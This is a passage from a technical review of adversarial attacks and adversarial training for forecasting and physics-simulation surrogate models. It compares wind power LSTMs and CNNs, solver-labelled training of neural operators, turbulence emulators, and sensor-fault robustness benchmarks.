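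Training on perturbed inputs can make a model less reliable if it keeps the original labels, because a real change in the input would also change the output. Suppose a system responds to wind $u_k$ with output $y_k = u_k - 0.5\,u_{k-1}$, so a sudden gust of 1 moves the output by 1 at first and then by 0.5 while the wind lasts. If the training data contain only steady winds, the model $\hat y_k = w_1 u_k + w_2 u_{k-1}$ fits them perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 0.5$. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction by up to $\varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. With the original labels, all of this movement counts as error, so training with a small $\varepsilon$ favors the weights that fit the data with the smallest $|w_1|+|w_2|$. That minimum is 0.5, whereas the true weights give 1.5. The trained model then responds to a sudden gust of 1 with at most 0.5 at first,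 no more than half the true response. If the labels were correct for the perturbed inputs, only the true weights would give zero error.

Training on randomly perturbed inputs with unchanged labels also weakens the model's response. Suppose a system's output is proportional to the wind, and the noise added to the training inputs has half the standard deviation of the wind. The best linear model then has $1/(1+0.5^2)$, or 80 per cent, of the true gain. This lower gain gives the most accurate predictions if the real wind sensor is equally noisy, but with a good sensor the model underestimates the effect of every gust.

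### Wind power forecasts

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tests adversarial training on two kinds of forecaster. The first is an LSTM, trained separately for each of ten Australian wind farms. It predicts a farm's power output over the next 8 hours from its output over the past 12 hours and the wind speeds forecast for the next 8. The second is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network designed for images, which predicts wind power for Germany as a whole. Its prediction for each hour uses five hourly maps of forecast wind speed, each with 100 by 85 points.

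The attacks changed only the forecast wind speeds, each by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. According to the power curve of a common turbine, a change this size should never alter the power by more than 10 per cent of the turbine's maximum. Heinrich and colleagues used projected gradient ascent with 100 steps, and also tried 100 samples of random noise, keeping the most harmful one. For adversarial training, they attacked every training sample in every round and trained only on the attacked samples, with the original labels.

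The table gives the typical error as a percentage of installed capacity.

| | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, adversarial training | CNN, ordinary training | CNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.90 | 13.24 | 5.24 | 6.22 |
| Random noise | 13.01 | 13.29 | 5.22 | 6.21 |
| Gradient attack | 15.30 | 14.99 | 46.18 | 7.77 |

The CNN forecast more accurately than the LSTM only when it wasn't under attack. Its error under attack was too large to be a correct response to a change in the wind. If the wind had really changed by 0.5 metres per second, the true power would have moved by no more than about 10 per cent of capacity, so the CNN would still have been wrong by at least 36 per cent. The LSTM's error rose by only 2.4 percentage points, which is less than a real change of that size could justify.

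Adversarial training made a large difference to the CNN but very little to the LSTM. It lowered the LSTM's error under attack by 0.31 points but raised its error without an attack by 0.34, so it would reduce the LSTM's average error only if more than half of all forecasts were under attack. It would reduce the CNN's average error if at least about one forecast in 40 were under attack.

Large percentage improvements are therefore easiest to achieve with models that were initially very vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2024) reports that defences including adversarial training reduced error by 72 per cent on electricity data and 95 per cent on hard-disk data. By the same measure, the CNN's error under attack fell by 83 per cent and the LSTM's by 2 per cent, although the LSTM was more robust before the training.

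### Scores for targeted attacks

Heinrich and colleagues also tried to steer the forecasts. Their targeted attacks aimed for rising, falling, constant or zigzag power. In their "semi-targeted" attacks, the aim was to increase the error while keeping the forecast within a chosen band, such as 50 to 75 per cent of capacity. To judge the results they defined two scores:

$$\text{PRS} = \min\Big\{1,\ \exp\Big(1-\frac{E_{\text{attack}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}\Big)\Big\}, \qquad \text{DRS} = \min\Big\{1,\ \exp\Big(1-\frac{D_{\text{clean}}}{D_{\text{attack}}}\Big)\Big\}$$

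Here $E$ is the forecast error, and $D$ is the forecast's distance from the attacker's target or band. The performance robustness score (PRS) falls when the forecast gets worse. If an attack doubles the error, the PRS is 0.37. The deformation robustness score (DRS) falls when the forecast gets closer to the target or band. The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the PRS and DRS, so it is low if either one is low.

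| Average TARS | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, adversarial training | CNN, ordinary training | CNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four targets | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Four bands | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |

An attacker could make the ordinary CNN forecast almost anything, even a zigzag. Adversarial training prevented most of this, although some forecasts remained easy to manipulate.

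For the same rise in error, the PRS gives a less accurate model a higher score because it divides by the clean error. The LSTM's error rose by 2.4 points, from 12.9 to 15.3, which gives a PRS of 0.83 if we apply the formula to the averages. (The published figure is 0.79 because Heinrich and colleagues average the scores of individual forecasts.) If the CNN's error had risen by the same 2.4 points from its lower starting value, its score would have been 0.63. The ordinary CNN is still far less robust than the LSTM, since its error rose by 41 points. But the adversarially trained CNN and LSTM have nearly the same PRS, 0.82 and 0.84, even though the CNN's error under attack is about half the LSTM's. Some of that difference in error comes from the task, because a whole country's output varies more smoothly than one farm's.

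### Why was the LSTM hard to disturb?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs matters. The LSTM receives 8 forecast wind speeds, and the CNN receives 42,500 for each hour it predicts. For linear models whose weights have the same $\ell_2$ norm and are spread evenly over the inputs, the largest output change possible under a given maximum-norm budget grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 73 times larger with 42,500 inputs than with 8.

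The results also suggest that the LSTM had learned something physically correct. In one example, the attack needed a budget of 3 standard deviations, or about 10 metres per second, to bring the forecast close to the attacker's target. The altered wind speeds often had a similar shape to the forecast power. To make the LSTM predict rising power, the attacker had to supply rising wind, and a correct model would also predict rising power from that input.

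The study doesn't test the two explanations separately. The two forecasters differ in architecture, data and number of inputs, so the results can't show which difference matters. One could test the first explanation by giving an LSTM the wind at thousands of points, or a CNN only a few regional averages.

Another possible explanation is that the LSTM relies mainly on the 12 hours of measured power it also takes as input, which the attacks did not change. Such a model would be hard to disturb through the wind speeds, but it would also miss real changes in the wind. Attacking the power measurements as well would show how much the LSTM relies on them.

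The result is therefore weak evidence about LSTMs in general. On the F-16 data, the LSTM was far more sensitive than networks that were slightly more accurate. If the LSTM in the wind study was robust because it had few inputs, the patrol-ship model doesn't share that advantage, since a perturbation of its input has 5,400 numbers.

### Asking a solver for the correct output

When a simulator is available, engineers can run it on the perturbed input and train the model on the result. The recent work on this method is on networks that replace slow physics simulations, and none of these networks is an LSTM.

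*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) studies neural operators, which map a whole input function, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point, to a whole solution. Sun compares attacks that maximise three quantities, which match the three definitions of a successful attack that Diochnos and colleagues describe for classifiers. $L_1$ measures the network's sensitivity, which is how much its prediction changes when the input is perturbed. $L_2$ is the distance between the network's prediction for the perturbed input and the solver's solution for the original input, $\|S(u+\vartheta)-S^*(u)\|$, where $S$ is the network, $S^*$ is the solver and $\vartheta$ is the perturbation. $L_3$ is the true error, the distance between the network's prediction and the solver's solution when both receive the perturbed input. To maximise $L_3$, the search has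 to run the solver at every step, and it works best if it can also compute gradients through the solver.

On Burgers' equation, with the largest budget, searches that maximised $L_1$ and $L_2$ found inputs with average true errors of 0.10 and 0.09, while a search that maximised $L_3$ found inputs with an average of 0.73. With the smallest budget, the difference was much smaller, with errors of 0.10 for both $L_1$ and $L_2$ and 0.13 for $L_3$. The published searches on ship and aircraft models all maximise the change in the model's own output, as $L_1$ does. If those models behave like Sun's, the searches may have missed the inputs that cause the largest prediction errors.

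Sun then trained networks on perturbed inputs and measured how much a new attack could increase their loss, which is half the squared error.

| Training on Burgers' equation | Increase in loss under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0092 |
| Random perturbations, old labels | 0.0428 |
| Random perturbations, solver's labels | 0.0080 |
| Perturbations that maximise $L_3$, solver's labels | 0.0031 |

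Training on random perturbations with old labels made the network almost five times as vulnerable as ordinary training did, while using correct labels made it slightly less vulnerable. This is the clearest evidence that wrong labels can do harm, but the harm depends on the system. For Darcy flow, which describes water seeping through porous ground, random perturbations with old labels reduced the increase in loss from 9.7 to 3.7 millionths, compared with 4.8 millionths using the solver's labels. Perhaps the small changes to the ground affected the flow so little that the old labels were nearly right.

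Training on the worst inputs can also make a network less accurate on ordinary ones. On Darcy flow, the $L_3$ method gave the lowest error on shifted test data but not on data like the original training set. This kind of training also takes a lot of memory, because computing a gradient through the solver requires storing every intermediate state. For a two-dimensional fluid simulation, Sun could run only six rounds of training, after which the error was lower on 1,015 of 1,442 test data sets.

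### Turbulence, with one solver run per state

Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, reduce the computation needed by searching with the network alone and running the solver only once for each state the search finds. Their convolutional network has 28 million parameters and predicts the next state of a turbulent fluid on a grid of 128 points in each direction. Much like the patrol-ship models, it then takes its own predictions as input without corrections, though it has no hidden state.

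They first measured how wrong the original label becomes when the input is perturbed. One solver step shrinks a typical random disturbance to 42 per cent of its size, but shrinks an error of the kind the network makes only to 94 per cent. If training adds such an error to the input and keeps the original label, the label is therefore off by nearly the whole error.

The new training data came from three sources:

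- 132 states that the network reached when running on its own predictions for up to 32 steps.
- 66 states found by attacks that changed the fluid's state by 5 per cent. Some attacks made the network's prediction stand still, some made it amplify small differences, and some made it violate physical laws.
- 44 states disturbed in directions that the real dynamics amplify or strongly damp.

The solver computed the next four steps from each of these 242 states, with the same random stirring of the fluid every time. These labelled states made up 30 per cent of the samples in further training.

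Dai and colleagues counted a run as failed when its energy rose or fell by a factor of more than 7.4, or when the flow almost stopped changing. The median run failed after 21 steps with the original network and after 721 steps with the new training. Training the network over four steps at a time on ordinary data gave a median of 89 steps. Adding about the same number of newly simulated states without disturbances gave a median of only 47, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more data.

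The attacks contributed to this result, but the states from the network's own runs contributed more. The median run lasted 396 steps without the 66 attacked states and 54 without the states from the network's own runs. When the attacked states were the only new data, it lasted 76. Using the solver inside the search to maximise the true error gave a median of 45 steps. This seems to contradict Sun's results, but this version of the search didn't compute gradients through the solver, and measuring how long a run lasts is a different test from measuring how accurately a model predicts one solution.

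The training also reduced the network's excessive sensitivity. Before it, one step could amplify a small disturbance by a factor of 2.86, while the largest factor found in the real dynamics was 1.04. Afterwards, the network's factor was 1.01. However, its loss on ordinary single steps was 1.7 times the original network's. In long runs, the enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, was still 7.4 times too high over the first 200 steps. A different type of network improved only from 17 to 35 steps.

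The practicality of this approach for a ship model depends on how fast the simulator runs. If one run takes seconds, generating thousands of labels is feasible. The battleship simulation takes several days per run, so 242 labels would take about two years on the same computer.

### Choosing the simulations and filtering the input

Roy and colleagues, who also use the solver's labels, study how to allocate a fixed number of simulations. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, they allow 600 solver runs on Burgers' equation. Their active learning method starts with 50 ordinary examples and adds 20 per round. Each round, differential evolution searches for bumps in the input that the network handles badly, and the solver labels new examples with bumps in those places. Between 30 and 70 per cent of the new examples have no bump, and the program raises this share if the error on ordinary inputs grows.

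They combine this with a denoiser, a small network that compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers, reconstructs the input from them, and mixes the reconstruction with the original. The main network, again not an LSTM, takes this mixture as input.

| Strategy | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps in 60% of examples | 3.97% | 4.53% |
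| Denoiser only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning only | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoiser | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Active learning reduced both errors, so the model became more robust without losing accuracy here. In the last row, however, the worst error found is lower than the error without a bump. That shouldn't happen for the same input, because the search allowed bumps of zero height. Either the two columns come from different test inputs, or the search missed the worst bumps, so 0.83 per cent is a poor estimate of the worst-case error.

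Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each strategy only once, on a single one-dimensional problem, and used the same kind of attack for training and testing. They also didn't compare their method with adversarial training on old labels, so the table can't show how much the correct labels contributed.

A denoiser could be risky for a ship model because it is meant to remove sharp, unusual features from the input, and a real gust is such a feature. Roy and colleagues mention this danger. Training the denoiser on correctly labelled gusts should reduce it, if the training data include gusts as short and strong as those the ship will meet.

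### Sensor faults and worst-case inputs

Most disturbances in practice come from faulty sensors, not an optimiser. In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) tested nine types of forecasting model on six data sets from power and water systems. They simulated ten faults, including drift, noise, missing data and a sensor stuck at one value. Each fault affected a tenth of the sensors, with gradually increasing severity. For each fault, they divided the model's normal error by its error with the fault and averaged the ratio over all severities. A model's robustness score is the product of its ten averages.

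| Model | Mean squared error on test data | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| RIMs, a recurrent network with separate modules | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Transformer | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary feedforward network | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| DLinear, a simple linear model | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The LSTM had the highest robustness score of all nine models but the second-highest error, while DLinear was the most accurate and had the lowest score. The score favours inaccurate models. If each fault raised both models' squared error by 0.02, the LSTM would score about 0.68 and DLinear about 0.47. But RIMs scored higher than the feedforward network, which was almost equally accurate, so recurrent networks may have a real advantage. The evidence is weak because the scores vary greatly between data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the LSTM.

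Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks rely more on recent measurements, so faults in earlier ones matter less. This would offer little protection against an attacker, who can alter the most recent measurements.

Windmann and colleagues didn't attack their models, so the LSTM's high score may not be related to its resistance in the wind power study. In the wind power study, random noise left the ordinary CNN's error practically unchanged, while the gradient attack made it almost nine times as large, which suggests that a model can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to attacks. Training on random pulses also gave mixed results for the water-tank LSTMs, which recovered faster but made larger errors during most disturbances.

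A fault test can find the worst case only if the worst perturbation resembles a fault. In this benchmark, a drifting sensor adds a constant offset. In the earlier 50-step example, a constant offset was the most damaging perturbation when the coefficient was 0.9 but had almost no effect when it was −0.9. Windmann and colleagues published their test program, so other researchers could add a gradient attack to it and compare how the same models rank under faults and under the attack.
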